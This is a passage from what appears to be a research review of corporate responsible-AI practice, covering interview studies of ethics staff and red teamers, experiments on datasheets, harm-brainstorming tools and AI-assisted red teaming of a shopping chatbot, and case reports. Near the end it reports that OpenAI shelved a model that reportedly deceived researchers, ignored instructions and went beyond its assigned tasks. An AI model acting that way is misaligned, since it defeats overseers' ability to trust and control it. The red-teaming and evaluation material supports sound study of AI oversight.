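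Some gaps in expertise directly affect products. In a 2022 study led by Deng, some participants tried to make a model fair by deleting the data on people's sex. This seldom works because a model can often infer sex from other details, which in the recruitment feature from the first section might include a women's college or a long career break. Balayn and colleagues (2023) watched practitioners run every fairness measure in a toolkit without understanding them and then use the results to argue that their model was fair. Fairness is even harder to assess in generative AI, because a system that writes free text has no single output to compare across groups, and practitioners struggle to say what a fair answer would be.

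### Launches, metrics and reorganisations

*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) gives the most detailed account of what hinders responsible-AI work. The four researchers, one of whom worked at Google, interviewed 25 people, mostly current or former ethics staff at technology and consulting companies. They also spent about 40 hours at industry talks, conferences and webinars in 2022. The interviewees generally found product teams friendly and willing to help, and their difficulties came from how the companies set deadlines, judged success and moved people around.

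Product managers controlled the time and money, and executives set launch dates partly to impress investors. One interviewee, Sam (all names are pseudonyms), said nobody was hostile to her suggestions, but teams told her they had no time and had to launch. Teams also tended to ask for an ethics review late, often after they had trained the model. If a reviewer discovers a week before launch that the recruitment feature learned from ten years of biased hiring decisions, the team can still add a filter or a warning, but it can't collect new data and retrain the model in time.

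This problem has persisted beyond the early years. Deng and colleagues cite interviews from 2024 and 2025 in which practitioners said short deadlines led to superficial bias checks. *PersonaTeaming* (2026), a paper on a tool for generating attacks, describes a similar problem in industry red teaming, which has to compete for time and attention within release cycles.

Many technology companies judge teams by a few "North Star" metrics, such as revenue or monthly users, which ethics work rarely improves. An intern called James worked on ways to slow down activity on a platform to reduce harm. To persuade the company, his team had to prove that it would lose more money by leaving activity alone than by slowing it down. Putting the burden of proof only on the people who want a change usually prevents the change, and James never saw anyone produce evidence that strong.

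Engineers also wanted numbers from the ethics staff. When they saw a tool that compares a model's performance across groups, they would ask whether they needed a score of 80% or 85%. The question is reasonable, since engineers have to know when a task is finished, but often no law or agreed standard sets a required score. Ethics staff then spent much of their time trying to define a measure of fairness when they could have been improving products. Ali and colleagues suspect that defining such a measure may be impossible in some cases. Some practitioners interviewed by Rakova and colleagues thought a misleading metric was worse than none.

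Frequent reorganisations undid some of the progress ethics staff had made. James had three bosses in a three-month internship and could not find out which projects colleagues had already tried. Reorganisations disrupt everyone, but they probably do more damage to people who depend on persuasion, because they have to build a new relationship each time their manager changes. A reviewer with a formal right to sign off on launches keeps that right under a new manager.

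### A fairness team that a director never consulted

Organisational researchers use the term decoupling for a gap between a company's formal policy and its practice, or between its practice and the intended result. The idea comes from studies of institutions such as schools. For example, a head teacher may announce a new teaching method to satisfy parents, but is not in the classroom to see whether teachers use it. Even if they all do, the school may avoid measuring whether pupils learn more.

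Ali and colleagues interviewed Siva, a director at a large technology company that had a fairness team. He said he had never needed to consult it. He thought small teams could not keep auditing every product, and said his own teams had their own standards, launch reviews and launch metrics. He also said he had never noticed an ethical problem shortly before or after a launch, because the company was "well-managed". Yet academics had publicly criticised his part of the company several times for racial bias in its algorithms.

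In Siva's division, the company's fairness experts seem never to have examined the products, though an outsider who knew only that the company employed such experts would have concluded that it checked its products for bias. His argument has some merit, since a small team cannot audit everything and local teams may be able to run good checks of their own. But good local checks should have found at least some of the problems that outside academics found.

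Late reviews are an example of the other kind of decoupling. The company follows its policy by holding the review, but too late to change the product much.

Ali and colleagues' interviewees sometimes did change products, usually by finding an ally or persuading a team that the change would improve the product, and the researchers do not conclude that ethics work is merely for show. Results depended so heavily on personalities that similar problems in the same company could end quite differently. Ali and colleagues also cite a survey by Costanza-Chock and others in which 80% of algorithm auditors said clients had failed to carry out some of their recommendations. That figure includes auditors who had this happen even once, so it does not measure the share of recommendations that companies ignore.

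### The personal cost of objecting

If a company has no settled procedure for stopping a bad launch, someone has to volunteer to object. Sam said that arguing loudly for "putting more brakes on it" was risky because the process did not provide for such objections. Dave, who had started the AI ethics work at his previous company, left because he expected to be the one who would find a serious problem and have to blow the whistle without protection. He said the people companies put under this pressure are often too junior to be making such decisions.

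Several interviewees thought that people from marginalised groups were both more likely to speak up, because they had experienced discrimination themselves, and more likely to suffer for it. Many mentioned Timnit Gebru's departure from Google as a warning. Rakova and colleagues also found volunteers who risked their own promotion to investigate a model and then struggled to fit this work into their performance reviews. Some of the people they interviewed had left their organisations within a year.

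Fear also affects the research. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people to get 25 interviews, and many of those who refused cited confidentiality agreements or advice from company lawyers. Four of the 25 would not allow a recording. The researchers also told participants in advance that they were interested in organisational barriers, so it is less surprising that participants described them. The overall effect on the results is hard to judge, because unhappy employees may be more willing to talk, but those with the worst stories may be bound by confidentiality agreements.

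Interviewees can also be wrong about causes. An ethics specialist whose advice is not acted on tends to blame the launch date or the leadership. A product manager might say that the advice was vague or came with no practical alternative, but most of these studies include few people who could say so. The complaints about deadlines and metrics are believable mainly because they recur across companies and years, and because engineers and managers who don't work on ethics describe the same pressures.

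### Red teamers in China

Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China for *Organization Matters*, a rare study from outside the West. The interviewees did red teaming for generative AI or worked closely with it, and included company employees, contractors and university researchers. Their average age was 26, more than half had under a year's experience, and only two were women.

Several of them described red teams made up of junior staff. One team was four part-time interns. In a government project, six junior testers faced 17 senior engineers on the "blue team", which defends the system. The work could also be distressing, because testers had to look at and label violent or pornographic output, and most companies gave them no psychological support. One woman said managers had moved men off pornographic material after complaints that it affected their private lives, and had gradually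 given the work to women.

The testers had limited control over what they tested. At one social media company, a team of four divided up a list of forbidden words and checked an AI system's comments for them. An outside expert testing a government chatbot received a list of 4,000 to 5,000 sensitive terms and wrote prompts to see whether the chatbot would repeat them. Such tests are easy to run and score, but a chatbot can give dangerous advice without using any word on the list. When Ren and colleagues asked whom the testing was meant to protect, they got vague and conflicting answers.

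Eleven interviewees said that red teaming began only after the product was built, and four said it sometimes happened just before release. By then a serious finding was expensive to act on, and managers did not always want one. A contractor recalled that on the fifth day of a test his boss hinted that the red team should let the blue team win, to avoid trouble later. Another contractor's team broke into a weather-prediction system and paused its sensors. The defenders could not repair the flaw because it was in the system's basic design, so the managers ordered the attacks to stop. Testers could usually recommend a filter or a small repair, but a finding that cast doubt on the whole design threatened the schedule and the people who had approved the design.

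Ren and colleagues call this resistance, and they also describe two subtler problems that weaken red teaming. First, testers who work alongside the developers start to think like them and attack where the defences already are. In one project, a manager told testers to skip published attacks because the engineers would already have fixed those, an assumption that only a test could confirm. Second, some companies aim only to satisfy the regulator. An engineer at an online retailer said her company would not be the least compliant in AI safety but would "aim to be the second least", since regulators were unlikely to single it out and stricter safety would annoy customers.

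There are only a few of these accounts. Both stories of managers stopping or softening a test come from contractors, and the study does not include their managers' versions. Five of the 17 interviewees were university researchers, who described freer and more systematic work. The study shows several ways a company could run a red-team exercise and count it in its annual report while learning almost nothing from it. It does not show how often Chinese companies suppress findings, and it gives no basis for assuming that red teams at Microsoft or Google work under the same conditions.

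Such accounts are hard to check by watching red teamers at work. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) explains that companies usually treat red teaming as confidential, and that academic teams do too until they publish. Its researchers therefore relied on 22 interviews of 40 to 60 minutes. To keep interviewees from describing an idealised version of their work, they based their questions on datasets and articles the interviewees had already published. This precaution is sensible, but it can only cover work that someone chose to make public.

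### When everyone believes in the cause

If commercial pressure explained all these problems, they should largely disappear in organisations that exist to do good. Do-Ngoc and Carmel (2026) tested a similar idea in *Beyond the principle-practice gap*. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they interviewed 14 people who build, study or oversee AI systems for fighting human trafficking. Some worked in companies, and others in policing, research or organisations that support survivors.

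Nearly everyone was committed to the cause, but they disagreed about what it required. The designer of a chatbot for people who may be victims assumed that an abuser might be looking over the user's shoulder, so the chatbot has no accounts, a button for leaving quickly, and sessions that reset after two hours of inactivity. By contrast, an investigator who searches the dark web was willing to use any personal data that might reveal exploitation, whatever the consequences. Telling either to care more about ethics would have achieved little, because both already wanted to help victims.

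Commitment also achieved little when people lacked authority or money. One researcher building a tool to assess the risk of forced labour at sea wanted to spend time with its future users, but the fellowship provided neither the funds nor the contacts, and the prototype remained unfinished. In other projects, tools fell out of use when staff left. By contrast, a team designing a screening tool for workers had enough information to see that photographs could put the workers in danger, and the power to act on it. The team decided not to collect the photographs, even though frontline staff wanted them.

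The study is small, and Do-Ngoc and Carmel relied on what people told them without watching the systems in use. Still, it suggests that profit isn't the only cause of the problems. A company could remove the pressure to launch and still get poor results if its reviewers had no budget or nobody had decided whose interests should come first.

### How common the programmes are

Interviews can show how a programme works or fails, but estimating how many companies have one requires a survey. The *AI Governance Profession Report 2025* (2025) reports that 77% of organisations surveyed in spring 2024 were working on AI governance, rising to more than 85% among those that used AI. These shares may well be higher now. The IAPP, the privacy professionals' association, produced the report with Credo AI, which sells AI governance products.

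The IAPP surveys its own members, and a company that employs a privacy professional is more likely than most to have rules for AI. This could greatly inflate the survey's figure. If only 40% of all companies were working on AI governance, but each of these was five times as likely as the others to have someone answer the survey, the result would still be 77%. A company might also count as "working on" AI governance when it has only set up a committee.

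The association is at least open about its methods. Its *Organizational Digital Governance Report* (2025) is based on a 74-question survey of members, open for eight weeks from April to June 2025, which drew more than 600 responses from 45 countries and territories. That averages about 13 each, so the results give some information about members in general but little about most individual countries. Because individuals respond, a large company may also appear more than once.

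Much of the new work has gone to people who already had another job. In an earlier IAPP survey, 57% of privacy functions had taken on responsibility for AI governance. Respondents complained of a lack of professional training (33%) and of qualified staff (31%). An existing department has the advantage of established procedures and some standing in the company. When the privacy function had the main responsibility, 67% of respondents to the IAPP's 2024 survey were confident that their organisation could comply with the EU's AI Act, significantly more than under other arrangements. However, the survey measured confidence rather than actual compliance, and these respondents were to some extent assessing their own departments.

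Privacy departments may have little spare capacity. ISACA (2026), a professional association for IT auditors and security specialists, found that the median privacy team shrank from eight people in 2025 to five in 2026. Half of the respondents expected their privacy budget to fall within a year, and 47% said their technical privacy roles were understaffed. The change in team size could partly reflect a different mix of companies answering each year. ISACA also asked only about privacy staff, so some companies may have moved people from privacy to AI work. If not, many privacy teams are taking on AI reviews with fewer people.

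Interview studies support the more pessimistic reading. Deng and colleagues repeatedly heard that responsible-AI teams were severely understaffed, especially in design, policy and user-facing work. Start-ups are worse off than large companies because they are trying to survive and can rarely afford a dedicated team. A survey that counts both a start-up's part-time volunteer and Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI as "AI governance" will therefore hide most of the important difference between them.

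### Where practitioners say the work succeeds

Practitioners also describe work that went well, and these accounts have several things in common, including early involvement. The people Ali and colleagues interviewed had good experiences when a team consulted them while still working out its idea. Several gave examples in which the right answer was to leave AI out of a feature. That advice is fairly easy for a team to accept before it has built anything, but very hard to accept afterwards.

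Support from senior managers is another recurring theme. In a few of the organisations that Rakova and colleagues studied, determined employees persuaded leaders to make responsible AI a company-wide priority, after which it became easier to get money and staff. The better-organised companies held teams to their commitments, gave employees a way to take problems to management, and treated the work as part of a paid job. Relying on volunteers can be unfair to them, and work that someone does in the evenings stops when that person gets tired or leaves.

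Tools and procedures seem to last longer when they fit what teams already do. Deng and colleagues report that some developers made fairness testing a habit when their employers helped them learn the tools, and that data scientists and product managers adapted fairness checklists to their own routines. Researchers have started to design tools with the people who will use them, but only 19 of the 161 papers propose something made for a particular product, industry or stage of development.

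Kate, another of the people Ali and colleagues interviewed, fits in by avoiding the words "fairness" and "ethics" and telling teams that she is there to help them make a better product. This is a good tactic, and what she tells them is often true. But it gives her little to say in favour of the safer choice when that choice makes the product worse for most users, as when Microsoft's stricter image filter, meant to protect children, blocked some harmless pictures.

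Outside pressure also helps programmes get started. Practitioners report that explaining a model's decisions became a priority once customers asked for it, and that the prospect of regulation helped them get staff and money. However, studies of finance, health care and recruitment, where privacy and discrimination laws already apply, found that some companies formally required fairness testing without assigning anyone qualified to do it.

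Nobody has separated the effects of these conditions. A company whose leaders care about the work will probably consult reviewers early, pay them properly and give them suitable tools, so any one of these could appear to explain its success. "Success" in these accounts usually means that a team took the advice or kept using the tool. The interviews contain hardly any evidence on whether the work reduced harm to people outside the company.

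Few of the success stories involve anyone with the power to stop a product. When Rakova and colleagues presented their early results at a workshop, several groups of participants recommended a veto that nobody could overrule, available to people at many levels of a company. They had not seen such a veto work. Deng and colleagues found that formal review boards are still fairly rare and often lack clear authority. Perhaps few companies have given anyone such a veto, or the people who hold one seldom agree to be interviewed.

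## Experiments: whether documents, assessments and AI assistance change what teams notice

To find out whether a checklist changes what practitioners notice, researchers have to compare them with similar people who don't have it. Interviews show only whether practitioners say it helped. Few studies make this comparison, and those that do are small and use invented tasks. Most find that people notice more problems when they have help, but it is less clear that they notice the most important ones.

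### Datasheets and interactive model cards

In *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics*, Boyd (2020) gave 23 machine-learning engineers and students a task with ethical problems planted in it. In the task, a chain of jewellery shops wanted software to detect faces on its security cameras, recognise repeat thieves and eventually predict suspicious behaviour. Participants received 171 photographs of faces, 71% of them of men and 89% of white people. Eleven participants, chosen at random, also received a datasheet describing the photographs. Everyone spent about 25 minutes making a plan while thinking aloud. Boyd then asked increasingly direct questions, ending with whether they had noticed any ethical or legal issues.

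| When the participant first raised an ethical problem | With a datasheet (11 people) | Without one (12 people) |
|---|---|---|
| While working, before any questions | 7 | 4 |
| In answer to general questions | 1 | 3 |
| When asked directly about ethics or law | 2 | 5 |
| Never | 1 | 0 |

The participant who never raised a problem had a datasheet but did not read it. The difference between seven out of 11 and four out of 12 is encouraging, but if datasheets had no effect, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 22% of the time. The recordings are more persuasive than the totals because they show four people raising their first problem while reading the datasheet, sometimes at a purely technical passage, such as the one on how the creators selected the photographs.

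Boyd's datasheet was unusually frank. It said that the source of the photographs was heavily male and white, and that the people in them might not have agreed to have them published. A company's own datasheet may be vaguer. Boyd also ran the sessions in July 2020, during the protests over the killing of George Floyd, when both groups were probably more alert than usual to racial bias and policing.

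All 12 people without a datasheet named a problem once Boyd asked. They evidently knew enough to see one, but either had not thought it was part of the task or had not thought to mention it. A direct question in a release review might therefore achieve much of what a datasheet does, with less work. Boyd suggests asking at irregular intervals, because people who are asked the same question at every meeting may learn to answer "no" out of habit.

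Noticing a problem did not always lead to a good solution. One engineer planned to compensate for the shortage of dark-skinned faces by automatically darkening photographs of light-skinned people. Another considered the same idea but dropped it because facial features differ as well as skin colour. Four people considered looking for a different dataset, and all four had received the datasheet.

Evidence on model cards is weaker because it is mostly opinion. Crisan, Drouhard and colleagues (2022), in *Interactive Model Cards*, designed a card that lets readers try their own sentences on a model and see how well it performs for particular groups. They first consulted ten experts, all of whom doubted that an analyst without specialist training would understand a standard card. They then interviewed 20 such analysts. They showed each analyst a standard card for a model that classifies text as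 positive or negative, and then demonstrated the interactive one.

Eighteen of the 20 found the interactive card easier to read and understand, and 15 said they would use it in their daily work. But everyone saw it second, after learning about the model from the standard card, and people tend to be polite about a prototype when its designers are in the room. The study did not test whether the analysts made better decisions, and the rise in downloads that Liang and colleagues found for models with new cards cannot show that either. However, one of the expert interviews shows how a card can prevent a mistake. The expert thought the model worked well for a particular group, then saw how few examples the figure was based on and changed their mind.

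### Tools that help people imagine harm

An impact assessment depends on the team thinking of possible harms. In *Farsight*, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested a tool that reads a developer's instructions for a language model and suggests uses, affected people and harms, along with news reports of related incidents. They randomly assigned 42 volunteers at Google to the full tool, a simpler version or a written guide. The guide combined Microsoft's harm-modelling questions with a published list of harm types, so it resembled what many companies already give their teams.

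Participants first spent up to ten minutes listing the harms that an email summariser might cause. They then used their assigned tool on a different product, and finally listed harms for an article summariser without help. People who had used the full tool listed 2.4 more harms on average than they had at the start, and those who had used the simpler version listed 3.0 more. Both effects are more than 1.2 standard deviations, which is very large by the usual standard. People who had used the written guide had the same practice but barely changed (a drop of 0.14), so practice alone probably doesn't explain the other groups' gains.

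The tool also seems to have changed how people thought. Before using it, most started from technical faults, such as a wrong summary. Afterwards, more started from the people who might use the product or be harmed by it. One participant described moving from protecting the company to considering its users.

It is less certain that the longer lists were better. Seven raters, including four of the paper's authors, scored the harms for likelihood and severity without knowing which tool had produced them. The average scores did not change significantly, but the raters barely agreed with one another. On a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement, they reached 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity. Scores this noisy could easily hide a real improvement or decline. The low agreement also suggests that a team with twelve possible harms on its list may disagree about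 which to deal with first, even if its members are experienced.

The volunteers in such studies may care more about responsible AI than most engineers do. Nahar, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model*, set out to reach engineers who care less. They began by observing about 22 hours of meetings at a technology organisation. One data scientist skipped the fairness section of a template, and another team filled in its templates after finishing the work, solely to show clients that it had complied.

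Nahar and colleagues then used a language model to write short, surprising stories about harm from a participant's own kind of system. In one, maintenance software keeps postponing repairs to an accessible lift because hardly anyone uses it, until the lift traps a disabled employee for hours. In a study of 29 practitioners, mostly people with no special interest in responsible AI, those who read such stories spent about ten times as long identifying harms as those who read ordinary ones, and added five times as many new categories of harm. The ratios are probably this large because the comparison group did very little, which fits what the researchers had seen in the meetings. Because the stories are severe and surprising by design, they may draw attention away from common, dull failures such as a form that rejects foreign addresses.

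Companies usually assess harm in groups. Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia (2026) tested AI assistance in that setting in *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment*. They held ten workshops with 54 people, who played the developers of either a companion chatbot or a system for allocating donor kidneys. Half of the teams could ask an AI tool for hints, related incidents or help sorting their ideas.

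| Ideas produced | Chatbot, with AI | Chatbot, without | Kidney system, with AI | Kidney system, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits | 68 | 29 | 33 | 27 |
| Risks | 96 | 80 | 46 | 42 |
| Safeguards | 78 | 54 | 59 | 29 |

The teams with AI produced 48% more ideas about the chatbot, but only 16 of the 79 extra ideas were risks. For the kidney system, only four of the 40 extra ideas were. Govers and colleagues report an overall gain of 22% for the kidney system, but the counts in their table give 41%. Outside raters found the assisted teams' chatbot risks somewhat more plausible and severe, but quality hardly improved for the kidney system. The AI mostly suggested faults in the model, while people thought more about slow effects on society.

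These results are fragile because there was only one team for each combination of product, brainstorming method and AI access, so one unusually knowledgeable or talkative team could account for much of a difference. People who used AI assistance to assess the chatbot also felt more confident about assessing its risks, less anxious and more comfortable recommending it to a friend. A company might misread this effect. These reactions are reasonable if people had found good safeguards, but an assessment that mainly reassures its authors could make a release less safe.

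### Dividing an audit between people and AI

AI can also help people test a finished product. Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026), in *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, had 71 students attack a shopping chatbot for 12 minutes with AI assistance and 12 minutes without, in varying order. Most of the students had never done red teaming. One assistant proposed attacks, another flagged possible failures in the conversation, and a third drafted the report. The students made the final decisions.

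The students succeeded in 11 of 248 attacks (4.4%) without AI assistance and 51 of 310 (16.5%) with it. They worked for a little over 14 hours in total under each condition, so they recorded one success about every 77 minutes without AI and every 17 minutes with it. Thirty students did better with AI, six did worse, and 35 found nothing in either condition.

However, the students decided whether an attack had succeeded, and the AI flagged possible failures for them only in the assisted condition. At the unassisted rate, 310 attacks would have produced about 14 successes. The other 37 successes could reflect better attacks, real failures the students would otherwise have missed, or harmless answers they counted because the AI flagged them. Attacks that students wrote themselves also succeeded more often in the assisted condition (12.9%) than in the unassisted one (4.4%). Perhaps the students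 learned from the AI's examples, as some of them said, but the AI's influence on their scoring could produce the same pattern. Having independent experts score the conversations without knowing the condition could separate these explanations.

There are signs that the students deferred to the AI. It flagged a failure in 275 of the 310 assisted exchanges, and in 96% of those the students recorded the same type of failure as the AI. They rated 43% of assisted exchanges as high or critical in severity, compared with 14% of unassisted ones. Some students said the AI had caught safety problems they would have missed, and others said it flagged harmless conversations. The students submitted 150 of the 160 reports the AI drafted unchanged. The AI's reports were about three times as long as the ones students wrote alone, and one student admitted not thinking much about them.

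The results suggest that AI is safer as a source of ideas than as a source of verdicts. A tester still has to try a suggested attack, but can easily submit a finished verdict or report without checking it. A company could ask testers to record their own judgement before they see the AI's, which would take a few seconds and show how often the two differ.

Park and colleagues also showed the results to four practitioners who evaluate AI for online shopping. The practitioners wanted to rerun a successful attack after a fix, and to know how current the AI's attack methods were. One said the job was becoming to "manage the red teaming agents".

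### Model cards written by language models

Documentation seems easier to hand over to AI, since so many models have no model card. In *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM*, Toma, Grewal and Bezemer (2026) had a language model write cards for 48 models from the models' research papers and technical files. About 54% of the cards were entirely correct. The rest typically had one inaccurate section, often because it contained speculation or cited a source that did not support the statement.

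This is good for a first draft, but a reader cannot tell which cards are among the 46% with an error. Someone who knows the model still has to check every section, which uses up part of the time saved. Toma and colleagues also chose popular models whose existing cards ran to at least 1,000 words. A model's research paper was the most important source, so the software will probably do worse on the obscure models that most need a card.

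Using a language model only to rearrange an existing card into standard sections was safer, and would make cards easier to compare. The typical card lost 4.5% of its individual facts, and the model put material in the wrong place in 1.9% of sections.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MetaGAI*, built a much larger test from 2,541 models and datasets. They found that systems that filled in more of the card tended to include more statements that their sources did not support. In a safety document, a blank section is usually better than an invented one, because readers can see that something is missing. Language models wrote the reference cards in this test, so a high score partly reflects agreement with other software, though human experts did rate a sample of 100 and preferred the edited versions to raw drafts.

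Zhang and colleagues also compared drafts by three language models. The drafts agreed closely on ethical considerations, but mainly because the sources contained so little about them. If nobody has measured how a recruitment model treats women over 50, for example, a writing tool can only leave the result out or make it up.

### Human, automated and mixed red teaming

Park and colleagues did not test a fully automated attacker, but their results and the earlier research they review suggest how the three approaches differ:

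| | People alone | Automated attackers | People with AI assistance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Limited by time and imagination, unless a public event brings in hundreds of testers | Very many attempts, though often similar to one another | Each person tries more kinds of attack |
| Main costs | Skilled time and exposure to disturbing material | Computing, and staff to check the scores and update the attacks | Testers' time as well as the upkeep of the AI |
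| Failures they find best | Harm that depends on who is asking and why | Known failures that software can recognise | Known failures, including some the tester would not have looked for |
| Failures they tend to miss | Rare ones that need many attempts | Harm specific to a field, and weaknesses that attacker and target share | Ones outside the AI's suggestions, if testers follow these too closely |

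In Park and colleagues' study, the shopping chatbot and all the AI assistants ran on versions of Google's Gemini 2.5, so they may share weaknesses. If Gemini doesn't recognise some kinds of bad advice as harmful, the chatbot may give that advice and the assistant may fail to flag it. Using a different company's model as the judge would reduce this risk but not remove it, since many models learn from similar data.

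The benefit of mixed testing also depends on team size. Students tried an average of 3.3 kinds of attack with AI and 2.5 without it, but the 71 students as a group had already covered every kind on the researchers' list without AI. A company with three testers therefore has more to gain from AI suggestions than one that can run a public contest. Six students noticed that their attacks had started to resemble the AI's, so a large team that relies on one tool might lose some of its variety.

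Success rates from different tests often measure different things, so comparing them can't reliably settle the choice. Besides the weaknesses Microsoft's researchers found in common metrics, there is a basic problem of validity, or whether a number measures what people take it to measure. Three decisions can change the rate even if the product stays the same.

The first is what counts as one attempt. If an attack works 2% of the time, testers who each try it once will report a success rate of about 2%. An automated system that tries it 50 times and counts a success if any attempt works will report about 64% (1 minus 0.98 to the power of 50). Both figures are correct, but the second is the success rate for an attacker who keeps trying.

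Testers also choose the goals. Getting a chatbot to swear is easier than getting it to help with a weapon, so a test with many mild goals will produce a higher success rate.

The judge matters just as much, because when successful attacks are rare, most of the successes an inaccurate judge reports can be false alarms. Suppose two products are identical, 5% of attacks on each succeed, and a different judge scores each product. Both judges catch 90% of the successful attacks, but the first also counts 10% of the failed attacks as successes, while the second does this with only 1%. The first judge will report a success rate of 14% and the second about 5.5%, so a reader might conclude that the first product is far more dangerous.

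A fair comparison of human and automated testing would give both the same product, goals and budget, count attempts in the same way, and send all the results to judges who don't know which method produced them. It would also report how many distinct weaknesses each method found, since many successful attempts may exploit the same one.

### A trial inside a company

Even a perfect laboratory test would leave out most of what determines whether a review works. Boyd's engineers had 25 minutes and no launch date, and Govers and colleagues asked groups of strangers to act as development teams. Most of the tools were prototypes, and their novelty may have held people's attention better than a compulsory form would after two years. None of these researchers followed a product to its users to see whether better notes led to less harm.

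A large company could find out more by adding a specialist review for a random half of its medium-risk products, which now get only the checklist, and comparing them with the other half. Products with the highest risk would always get the full specialist review, and trivial ones would stay on the checklist. Nobody would get less protection than before, which answers the most obvious ethical objection.

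The company should assign whole teams instead of single products, because a team that learns something from a specialist will use it on its next product too. It should also tell teams their assignment when they register a product, because some teams will fix problems early if they expect a specialist to look, and those fixes are part of the review's effect. The final count should include products that teams delay or withdraw, since stopping a bad idea may be the review's most useful effect.

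Just before launch, testers who do not know which products had a specialist would run the same tests on every product and count the remaining serious problems. Suppose they find at least one in 20% of the products that had only the checklist and in 10% of those that also had a specialist. The company would need about 200 products in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, and somewhat more because products from the same team resemble one another. Microsoft's yearly caseload is several times that size, so it could probably find enough products.

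Harm after release is much harder to measure because serious incidents are rarer. If specialist review cut them from 2% of products to 1%, the trial would need about 2,300 products in each group to detect the difference. The company would also have to fix any serious problem found in the final tests, which would shrink that difference. Incident reports would still be worth collecting, but one year of them would probably not be enough to show whether review reduces harm.

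Meta reviews enough projects to run a larger trial. It could send a random sample through both automated and human review and have a third group judge the disagreements. This would supply the error rates missing from its case for automation. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) proposes standards for trials of how AI affects people's performance. These standards would be relevant wherever reviewers work with AI.

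The main obstacle to such a trial is probably the risk to the company rather than the statistics. The company might learn that an expensive review achieves nothing, or create a record of problems it knew about, which lawyers could later demand. Publishing the plan in advance and giving an outside research group the right to report the result would make it harder to hide a bad result, but would also make some companies less willing to start.

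## Case reports: products stopped, missed or released despite review

Without trials of that kind, outsiders learn how reviews work in practice mostly from individual products that made the news. These cases include details that annual reports leave out, such as who raised a doubt and who overruled it. But the details come from leaks, court testimony and company statements, often from people with something to gain.

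A review can fail at several points. The company may skip it, managers may set aside a reviewer's doubts, or reviewers may approve something they should have refused. The harm may also come from a use that nobody at the company foresaw.

### Products that review changed or stopped

In June 2022 Microsoft announced that its Face service would stop guessing people's emotions, gender and age from pictures. The features were closed to new customers at once, and existing customers had a year to adapt. *Microsoft's framework for building AI systems responsibly* (2022), by Natasha Crampton, the company's chief responsible AI officer, explains the decision. Experts inside and outside Microsoft had pointed out that scientists do not agree on what "emotions" are, and that guesses from faces may not hold across regions and groups of people. Microsoft made the change to bring the service into line with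 its revised Responsible AI Standard, so the case is fairly good evidence that an internal rule can lead a company to remove features that customers already use.

The decision came late, though, as Microsoft had offered emotion recognition since 2015. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru found that Microsoft's software misclassified the gender of about 21% of darker-skinned women and no lighter-skinned men. Microsoft had no Standard in 2015, but a reviewer could have asked for this kind of evidence before the first sale. The company kept the technology for Seeing AI, an app that describes the surroundings to blind people, so it was judging individual uses rather than banning the technique.

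On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, as Ray (2026) reported for the news site TheWrap in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) summarises a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI had planned an October launch and expected a big improvement at tasks done without human help. According to the same report, the model did not follow instructions in internal tests, tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks. *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (Moon, 2026) cites separate reporting by the *New York Times*.

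This is probably the clearest public example of tests stopping a leading model. Stopping it may have been a fairly small sacrifice for OpenAI, which had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two more models the week before. A later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November. An outsider would have to compare the stopped model's results with GPT-6.2 Astra's on the same tests to judge whether OpenAI had repaired the behaviour or relaxed its standard.

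### The Bing test in India

Microsoft and OpenAI reviewed powerful models through a joint Deployment Safety Board. Microsoft's *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response* (2023) dates the board's processes to 2021. The two companies agreed on capability thresholds, and a model that reached one needed a review before its first release or later deployment. Microsoft wrote that GPT-4 had gone through this process.

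Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI until April 2024, gave a less flattering account two months after leaving, in a *New York Times* story reprinted by the NZ Herald. He said that Microsoft quietly began testing a new version of its Bing search engine in India in 2022, and that some OpenAI employees believed it contained GPT-4, which was then unreleased. He had heard that Microsoft did not have the board's approval. He said the board learned of the tests from reports that Bing was acting strangely towards users, and then did nothing to stop the wider launch.

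Frank Shaw, a Microsoft spokesman, denied this. He said the Indian tests had used no OpenAI models and that a predecessor of the board had approved the first GPT-4 product before its release in early 2023. His mention of a predecessor is a little odd because Microsoft had dated the joint board's processes to 2021, though the companies may have had a procedure before they had a formal board.

Microsoft first denied and then confirmed that the tests had used GPT-4, according to Madhyamam Online's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, which summarises an April 2026 investigation in *The New Yorker*. The investigation also found that OpenAI had advised against the test. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of a book by the reporter Keach Hagey, adds that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, did not tell his board about the test. He had also told the board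 that the joint committee had approved three changes to GPT-4, when it had approved only one.

Microsoft had warnings about Bing's chatbot before its public launch. In November 2022 a user in India complained on a Microsoft forum that a chatbot named Sydney had called them "irrelevant and doomed", according to Fortune (2023). OpenAI had also warned Microsoft against rushing GPT-4 into Bing, according to Business Standard's *Microsoft rushed Bing AI co-pilot despite warnings from OpenAI*, which draws on the *Wall Street Journal*. In February 2023 Bing's new chatbot told the columnist Kevin Roose that its name was Sydney, that it loved him and that he was unhappily married. Semafor criticised Microsoft for not disclosing at first that it had tested the chatbot in India, or what it might have learned there.

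Yusuf Mehdi, a Microsoft vice president, defended public testing at the time, saying, "You can't build the perfect product in a lab." The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence* quotes him but argues for keeping products in the lab until they are safe. Mehdi has a point, since hardly anyone would have thought to test for declarations of love. But a trial in one country protects people elsewhere only if someone reads the complaints and can hold back the next stage of the release.

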